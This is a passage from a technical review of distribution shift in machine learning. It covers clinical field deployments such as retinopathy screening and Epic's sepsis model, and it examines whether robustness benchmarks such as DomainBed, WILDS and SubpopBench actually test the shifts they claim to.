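Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In Thailand's national screening programme, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, and results can take up to ten weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could give results in minutes.

Even a dataset from the programme itself can be an incomplete test. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 images from the programme, but all of them were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess, so the results can't show how a system performs on the photographs that were left out.

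Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed the system in use at 11 Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and what clinics with limited resources could provide. The lower image quality is a shift in the inputs, but its effect depends on what the clinic does with an unusable image. Beede and colleagues also report that the nurses differed in how well they could judge the photographs themselves. The system's benefit therefore probably varied with the nurse using it.

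Beede and colleagues studied the causes of problems but did not measure a drop in accuracy, so their study doesn't show what share of any loss came from the data. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later report on the Thai programme, gives an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients to specialists, for reasons that included eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images. A bad photograph could therefore make a patient travel and take up a specialist's time even if the system never made a wrong diagnosis.

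*From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter about the clinic study, concluded that the technology "isn't working well in production yet". The later result suggests that the classifier worked fairly well and that much of the difficulty was in fitting it into the clinics. But specialists checked every image in that study as a precaution, so it does not show how safe the system would be without those checks.

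### A sepsis model in American hospitals

Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. It trained the first version on data from three health care organisations and reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) then tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

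In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the discrepancy to differences in how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset at the time a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after an intervention. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The discrepancy may therefore not be a typical distribution shift, in which a model from some hospitals fails at another.

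Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how much the timing matters. They used the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of its scores counted:

| Scores that count | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
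| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The patients and the model are the same in every row, so a distribution shift can't explain the difference. The model's inputs include orders, such as those for antibiotics, that doctors place when they already suspect sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal criteria. A high score at that point may be correct, but the doctor learns little from it. Part of the drop may also occur because less information is available earlier in a stay.

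Differences between patients probably matter too. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. But sepsis may be harder for any model to recognise in very sick patients, so this result doesn't separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the cases. The Michigan studies don't measure how much of the difference in performance is due to a shift, but they show that the choice of scoring rule can change the AUC by 0.40, at least twice the gap between Epic's result and the 2021 one.

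### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that each health system can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared Epic's internal results with 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83–0.86, and the field results were 0.82–0.92. The internal test had predicted the AUC fairly well, but other results that matter to a hospital varied more:

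| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients or get many more false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. The last row reflects differences in how quickly hospitals get a blood count, without which the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour.

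The agreement between the two sets of AUCs is weaker evidence than it looks. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how well the model would transfer without that step. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have led them to order more cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

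In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running the model at nine hospitals with its scores hidden from staff. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range is wider than the one in Epic's internal results, even though the patients and scores were the same for all three definitions.

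Even with one definition of sepsis, researchers have to decide what counts as a single prediction. They usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff see every score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction across 31,951 hospital stays.

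### The cost of field evidence

Only a field study can show how many photographs a clinic can't use or how many alerts a ward has to check. But these studies can take years to appear. The four-system study of Epic's second version came out more than three years after that version was released, and by August 2025 the model was already running in 731 hospitals. Much of the material is also private. Epic gave Wong and colleagues its internal results in a video meeting, and the four health systems shared no patient data with each other. As with the StreetView shopfronts, other researchers can't simply download the data and try a new method.

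Field studies are also hard to control and repeat. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently at the same time, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A result from one hospital may also not apply to another, as the different cut-offs show. The study was large, but it did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

A shared dataset avoids most of these difficulties. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises benchmarks that claim to measure general ability, but its history of the field also shows why researchers wanted shared tests. In speech recognition and translation, common data and automatic scoring let researchers test ideas hourly instead of getting results twice a year. In face recognition, few groups reported results on the same images before a US government programme began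 building a common database in 1993. According to the programme's organisers, there had been "no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

How good a proxy has to be depends on who is using it. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish between evaluating a learning method and evaluating a model for a particular application. A researcher comparing training methods mainly needs the benchmark to rank them correctly. A hospital also needs to know how often the model will be wrong, at what cut-off, and how staff will respond to its alerts. Of the 195 model-evaluation papers they sampled, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, while only 53 used data from a different one (some did both). Most of these papers would therefore give a hospital little help in answering its questions.

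Fang and colleagues' results suggest that practical datasets can at least be useful proxies for each other. On five of their six datasets, a model's average score on the others helped predict its accuracy, even after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. The exception was the satellite image dataset, where nearly every model was close to perfect.

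## Do widely used benchmarks contain the shifts they are meant to test?

Many specialised training methods are designed to keep a model from relying on spurious correlations, also called shortcuts. ERM has no such protection, yet it performs no worse than these methods on DomainBed and most of WILDS, which were built to test robustness. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) still found no clear evidence that the specialised methods outperform ERM across standard benchmarks.

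The methods may not work, but the benchmarks may also contain few shifts that make a shortcut harmful. In that case, even a perfect method would gain little on them.

### When a shortcut still pays

Suppose a model can use two clues to predict a yes-or-no label. One is a shortcut that gives the right answer on 90% of the training examples, and the other is the real feature, which gives the right answer on 75%. If the two clues err independently, they disagree on 30% of examples, and the shortcut is right in three quarters of those disagreements. The most accurate rule is therefore to follow the shortcut every time, and ERM tends to learn that rule.

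The table shows the accuracy of this rule and two others on ID data and on two possible test sets. The real feature stays 75% reliable throughout.

| Model | ID data (shortcut right 90%) | Test A (shortcut right 80%) | Test B (shortcut right 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the real feature | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follows each clue on a random half of examples | 82.5% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| Follows the shortcut | 90% | 80% | 10% |

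Test A has a real distribution shift, and the shortcut model loses 10 points on it. It still beats the model that ignores the shortcut, so a researcher who used only test A would conclude that ERM was the better method. On test B, the same model does far worse than guessing. The shortcut does harm once it becomes less reliable than the real feature, which here means falling below 75%, even if it doesn't reverse completely.

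Across models, each extra point of ID accuracy comes with a gain of a third of a point in OOD accuracy on test A, but a loss of more than four points on test B.

### Accuracy on the line

Most benchmarks look like test A. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, on both ID and OOD data. On many datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, and a model's ID accuracy nearly determined its OOD accuracy.

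Before fitting the line, they convert each accuracy p to Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probit transform is similar to the logarithmic scale that Taori and colleagues used for effective robustness. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The table gives R², the share of the variation in converted OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes.

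| Training data | Test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered objects | The same objects with altered lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| WILDS satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| WILDS wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
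| WILDS wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's size, settings or training length only moved it along the line, as did training it on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. The fit in the last row is much weaker than in the others, although Miller and colleagues list the wildlife data among their precise trends.

The researchers also report clear exceptions to the trend between ID and OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%, and averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter. Splitting the wildlife photographs differently also weakened the trend. On CIFAR-10 pictures with ordinary random noise, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the pictures.

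A simple model accounts for both the line and some of the exceptions. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, Miller and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

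with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% ID accuracy should get Φ(0.7 × 2), or 91.9%, under the shift.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifier learned. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. A shift that reverses a shortcut violates this assumption because it changes the feature the classifier relies on. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a line for test B.

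Where the linear trend between in-distribution (ID) accuracy and accuracy under the shift holds, developers can choose the model with the best ID accuracy and expect it to be among the best under the shift. Miller and colleagues say that this depends on conditions that are not always met, and that researchers should not work on ID accuracy alone.

### Inverse correlations in real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies overlooked patterns like test B because they compared too narrow a selection of models. Teney and colleagues took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze all but the last layer of each, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy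 tended to have lower OOD accuracy.

This pattern is easy to miss because differences between networks can hide the trend within each one. When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks on one plot and kept only the versions with ten passes, the ID accuracies were almost identical and the OOD accuracies were scattered, much as Miller and colleagues had found.

The ordinary ERM models have similar ID accuracies, so the clearest evidence comes from models that Teney and colleagues trained to rely on different features. They trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty whenever two layers in a set responded to the same features. Some of the resulting models had lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy than the ERM models. In some plots, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell.

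Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one of the four, a small language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the test papers came from a different period. This is good evidence that the pattern can occur under an ordinary shift. Another, Waterbirds, is weaker evidence about real data, because its makers pasted birds onto backgrounds and reversed the link between bird and background in the test set. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common inverse correlations are.

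Their result matters for comparisons between ERM and other methods. Under DomainBed's simplest selection rule, researchers keep the version of each method with the highest ID accuracy. If a method gives up some ID accuracy to avoid a shortcut, this rule discards the versions that would have shown its benefit.

### The argument that benchmarks are misspecified

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that many popular benchmarks can't measure robustness to shortcuts. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the test data. By this definition, test A is misspecified and test B is well specified.

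They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. An earlier workshop paper on the same idea, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the correlation between the shortcut and the label must either reverse at test time or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the example above, "sufficiently weak" means below 75%. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

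Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then checked leading datasets for accuracy on the line, and most of them had it, which meant they failed the test. According to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the datasets that failed include many image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers also found that shortcuts are a concern in CivilComments, the toxic comment dataset.

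*Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark with deliberate shortcuts, also argues that some benchmarks lack the shift they are meant to test, and gives the WILDS satellite images as an example. The mix of land uses in these images differs between Africa and other regions, so a model could use the region as a clue. The test images come from later years, but the split does not reverse the relationship between region and land use. The paper accepts that Colored MNIST has a shifting shortcut, but considers coloured digits too simple to represent real shortcuts.

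*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes the difference with two terms from an earlier framework. In a diversity shift, the test inputs are of a kind absent from the training data. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data changes or reverses in the test data. A suite can contain many diversity shifts and cause large drops in accuracy without testing for correlation shifts.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues advise designers of new benchmarks to look for natural interventions, which are unplanned events that change the usual correlations. Their example is a pandemic, which could suddenly change which patients have chest X-rays and why. Stanford HAI lists three recommendations from the paper for existing benchmarks: preferring datasets without accuracy on the line, not relying on averages across datasets, and not choosing models with a test that differs from the intended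 use.

The first recommendation needs care. If a well-specified benchmark can't have accuracy on the line, finding the line is good evidence of misspecification. But its absence doesn't show that a benchmark is well specified, because other things can break the line. Random noise did so on CIFAR-10 without any shortcut reversing. Miller and colleagues suspect that the scatter on Camelyon17 arises partly because so many patches come from the same few slides. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A designer who searched only for datasets without the line might therefore collect noisy datasets instead of informative ones.

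Misspecification also can't fully explain why ERM does so well. Colour is an unreliable shortcut in Colored MNIST, yet in DomainBed IRM scored barely better than guessing on this dataset unless the researchers tuned IRM on test data. Even when specialised methods do win on such data, the margin can be small. On one version of Colored MNIST with 2,000 training examples, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports 91.0% for IRM, 90.0% for ERM and 93.0% for a model given no colour information. With 500 examples, IRM beat ERM by 3 points but was 10 points behind the model without colour. Better benchmarks would show whether a method avoids shortcuts, but many current methods might still do poorly on them.

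### Looking for failures inside a benchmark

A benchmark that shows accuracy on the line overall may still contain many examples on which a shortcut fails. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding these examples.

The researchers train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record which OOD examples each one gets right. OODSelect then looks for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlates most negatively with their ID accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights, with a penalty if their sum differs from the chosen size. The researchers choose the subset using some of the models and measure the correlation on others.

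The table shows the largest subset they found for each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, usual test hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from a different collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
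| Camelyon17, usual validation hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Across all the chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.86, but on a selected subset of 55,000 it was −0.60. The chest X-rays are the only dataset in which such a subset makes up more than half of the test data.

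Because the researchers chose these examples for their negative correlation, it's unclear how much the result means. They measured the correlation on separate models from those used to choose the examples, which is good evidence that the method doesn't merely fit the quirks of particular models. The pattern weakened but persisted even when the two groups of models had different designs. OODSelect also didn't just pick hard or mislabelled examples, since the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models got wrong most often.

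Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that, as far as they know, had not been trained on the ID datasets. On the same subsets, these models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. This is consistent with the other models having learned a shortcut from the ID data, but the researchers warn that it doesn't show that the vision-language models are robust.

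None of these checks shows that the benchmark contains a harmful shift, as an example with test A illustrates. In a test set of 100 examples, the shortcut is right on 80 and the real feature on 75, and on 20 examples only the shortcut is right. Removing six of those 20 leaves 94 examples, of which the real feature is right on 75 and the shortcut on 74. Higher ID accuracy now goes with lower accuracy on 94% of the test set, even though the shortcut helps on the full set.

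Selecting examples this way can also reverse the order on ID data, where there is no shift. The shortcut leads by 90 to 75 on 100 examples, and removing 16 that only the shortcut gets right reverses the order on the other 84. Real models also differ in general ability, which makes such subsets harder to find, and the small subset for PACS shows that the search doesn't always succeed. But the size of a subset alone doesn't show that a shortcut became less reliable in the test domain. Running OODSelect on ID test data would give a useful baseline.

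The subsets better support a narrower claim, that more accurate models can be worse for a large and stable group of cases. This matters most if someone can describe the group in advance. For the X-rays, the selected patients differed from the rest in sex, race and medical devices, and 68% had a certain type of finding in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all patients. These differences are statistically significant but too small for a doctor to use them to identify which patients are at risk. For the photograph datasets, AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of what the selected images had in common, including "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs.

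Choosing the groups before testing avoids the problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests text classifiers on data where a cue about an actor predicts the label in training. The test data have three known parts:

| Test condition | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue agrees with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |
| Simple average | 73.4% | 70.4% |

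ERM has the higher average, but its accuracy falls by almost 30 points between the second condition and the third, while IRM's falls by less than 6. The average doesn't show this because ERM's gains when the cue is helpful offset its losses when the cue is misleading.

Three studies of Camelyon17 found different relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues found no clear trend, Teney and colleagues found an inverse one within single networks, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a positive one across 944 models on the full test sets. Whether a dataset shows accuracy on the line therefore depends on the models as well as the data, and the same dataset might pass or fail an audit depending on which models the auditors train.

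### When the same inputs call for different labels

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing benchmarks for tabular data about people concentrate on covariate shift and neglect concept shift, where the correct label for the same inputs changes.

They first checked five common tests of shifts between demographic groups. In one, a model learns from white men and then makes predictions for non-white women. They measured how much each shift matters by its relative regret, which is how much higher the model's error on the new group is than the lowest error the same type of model could achieve there. If the errors were 22% and 20%, the relative regret would be 22/20 − 1, or 10%. The relative regret was small on all five tests, so the relationship between inputs and labels was largely the same in both groups.

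Liu and colleagues then built the WhyShift benchmark from US census data and records of traffic accidents and taxi trips. To separate the two causes of a drop in accuracy, they compare places on inputs common to both. They weight each input x in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its densities in the old and new place. This weight is large only where both densities are. Any accuracy lost between the two places on these shared inputs must come from a change in the labels, and the rest of the drop comes from the change in inputs.

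Among 169 pairs of places or periods with a drop of more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of cases. The table shows seven examples, with R² measured across 22 methods and many settings of each:

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² between old and new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
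| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Accuracy in the original location predicted accuracy in the new one well only in the last two rows, where changes in the inputs account for most of the drop. The shift in the last row is also artificial, since Liu and colleagues had to resample Californians by age to get a large covariate shift. R² does not fall steadily as concept shift increases, though, since the taxi data have the most concept shift but not the lowest R².

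Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tables because important columns are missing. Two people with the same age, education and job may have different incomes in California and Puerto Rico because the local economies differ in ways the census form doesn't record. In their analysis, the relationship between the recorded columns and income changed most for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Photographs usually contain most of what a person needs to label them, so concept shift is probably rarer in image benchmarks, and the WhyShift results may not apply to them.

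Concept shift also needs a different remedy. A model that avoids shortcuts may do well in every domain if the real feature stays reliable. But if the same input has different correct answers in two places, no single model can be best in both. Developers then need data from the new place or a new column that explains the difference.

### Are reversals too rare to matter?

The opposite view is that benchmarks without reversals are realistic. If shortcuts in natural data usually keep working, test A is representative and test B is an artificial stress test. Teney and colleagues cite a large 2022 study in which Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned many image models and found no case where more accurate models were less robust. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge the argument. On this view, a correlation that holds across a whole test set from a new domain isn't spurious.

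Some evidence from medicine also suggests that reversals have to be severe before they change which method is the best choice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data and reversed them at test time. The specialised methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the shortcut was so strong that ERM relied on it completely. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

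Whether the shortcut is worth following depends on how often reversals occur and how much they reduce accuracy. In the earlier example, following it gains 5 points on test A and loses 65 on test B. A developer who cared only about average accuracy should avoid the shortcut if the chance of meeting test B is more than 5/70, or about 1 in 14. None of these studies measures that chance, and it can't be estimated from WILDS because its makers selected harmful shifts.

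A shortcut can also hold in nearly all the available data and still fail for the people who most need the model. Stanford HAI describes a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the collapse, to treat it. Images from another hospital would probably contain the same correlation, so the model could score well on them. But a patient with an undiagnosed collapsed lung has no tube, and a test set that represents a hospital's archive may contain few such patients.

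## How many kinds of shift should a suite cover, and can one score sum them up?

If a suite has only one kind of shift, researchers can choose a method that helps with that shift but hurts performance on others, just as DeepAugment improved performance on ImageNet-R but reduced it on photos of French shopfronts. Designers therefore want a variety of shifts, but including many datasets doesn't guarantee it, and the more the shifts differ, the harder it is to combine the results into one score.

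### Many datasets, few kinds of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured how much diversity shift and how much correlation shift a dataset contains. Let z stand for the features of an image that don't determine its label, such as colour or background. If p is the distribution of the training data and q that of the test data, the two measures are

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features that occur in only one of the two sets

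correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz, over features that occur in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. If 40% of the test images are sketches, but none of the training images are, and nothing else differs, the diversity shift is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. For correlation shift, suppose half the digits in each set are red and half are green. In training, 90% of the red digits and 10% of the green ones have the label 1, and in the test set these percentages are swapped. Each colour contributes √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8, and the correlation shift is half the sum of the two contributions, or 0.8.

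Nobody has a complete list of such features for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a neural network to tell, from an image and its label, which of the two sets the image came from. They estimate how common the network's learned features are in each set. On a version of Colored MNIST with a reversal like the one above, they got 0.67 for correlation shift and 0.00 for diversity shift. When they added blue to the test digits only, they got 0.00 for correlation shift and 0.93 for diversity shift.

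Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 had mostly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, NICO and a version of CelebA had mostly correlation shift. A researcher could therefore test a method on drawings, wildlife and tumours and still cover mainly diversity shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms*, a recent example with tabular data, tests models on 40 regression datasets but creates every shift the same way, by cutting a region out of the training data and testing there. The paper states that it studies only diversity shift.

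Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other methods on the seven datasets. They gave each method a ranking score, adding a point for every dataset where its accuracy was above the margin of error around ERM's accuracy and subtracting one where it was below. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | Diversity shift, average accuracy | Diversity shift, ranking score | Correlation shift, average accuracy | Correlation shift, ranking score |
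|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% | 0 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 68.5% | −1 |
| SagNet | 70.4% | +1 | 62.0% | −2 |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 71.7% | +1 |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | −1 | 63.7% | +1 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 73.0% | 0 |

None of the 15 methods beat ERM on both groups of datasets, whether by average accuracy or by ranking score. By ranking score, MMD, a method that aligns a model's features across domains, is better than ERM on diversity shift and worse on correlation shift. By average accuracy, it is worse on diversity shift and better on correlation shift. MMD gained at most half a point on three of the diversity datasets and lost 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. On the correlation datasets, it gained 20.8 points on Colored MNIST and lost a little on the other two.

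IRM's high average also comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues tuned every method on test data. They caution that noise makes it unclear whether methods behave consistently across datasets with the same kind of shift. The results are good evidence that one group of datasets can't stand in for the other, but weaker evidence that any one method suits a particular kind of shift.

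### A finer division

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide subpopulation shift into four types: spurious correlations, attribute imbalance (an attribute, such as a kind of background, is rare in training), class imbalance (a label is rare), and attribute generalization (an attribute appears only in the test data). Their benchmark, SubpopBench, has 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and they trained over 10,000 models on it to compare 20 methods.

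The existing methods improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but they did little for attribute imbalance and did worse than ERM for unseen attributes. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a final classifier, and gave rare groups more weight while training one part or the other. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM.

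| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the final classifier would look like a general remedy on a suite made up of spurious correlations and class imbalance, but useless on a suite of unseen attributes. The division between types of shift is rougher than it appears in the table, because Yang and colleagues assign each dataset to its dominant type, and several datasets contain two or three.

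None of this gives a fixed number of shifts that a suite should cover, but a reasonable test is whether adding a shift changes which methods do well. If it doesn't, another dataset mostly adds running time. Tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, can overlap a lot. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a single factor explains 67.1% of the variance in scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks. In one of the benchmarks, a few tasks chosen after the results were known ranked the systems almost exactly as the full set did.

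### When benchmarks for the same problem disagree

Benchmarks for the same kind of shift can also rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares the published SubpopBench results for different datasets. DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer on balanced data, ranked first in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but second to last on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, water or dim light.

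This reversal depends on whether the methods had access to group labels. Bell and colleagues used results from runs with those labels. In the runs without them, Yang and colleagues found that DFR was best on both datasets. The NICO++ scores are also noisy. The dataset has 17,483 test images and up to 360 combinations of object and setting, so an average group has about 49 images. At 35% accuracy, one group's score would have a standard error of about 7 points, while the methods' scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

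Still, the disagreement raises the question of which benchmarks to trust. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations. First, ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is no gap for other methods to close. Second, different methods should get different scores. Third, the benchmark's ranking of methods should agree closely with the rankings from similar benchmarks, and less closely with those from dissimilar ones.

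The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues train one model by ERM and another with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, which discourages the model from using the shortcut. They then compare how much probability the two models give to the correct labels in the worst-performing test group:

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ERM model)]

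If the reweighted model gives the right answer for an image a probability of 60% and the ERM model gives it 20%, the log ratio for that image is log 3, or about 1.1. A high K means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K depends on the model as well as the data, which is an advantage over measuring only how often the shortcut and the label occur together. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise, the recorded backgrounds would still match the labels, but no model could use the backgrounds as a shortcut.

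The table shows results for nine of the datasets. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, so higher values are better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups | Spread of scores across methods | Agreement with similar benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
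| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

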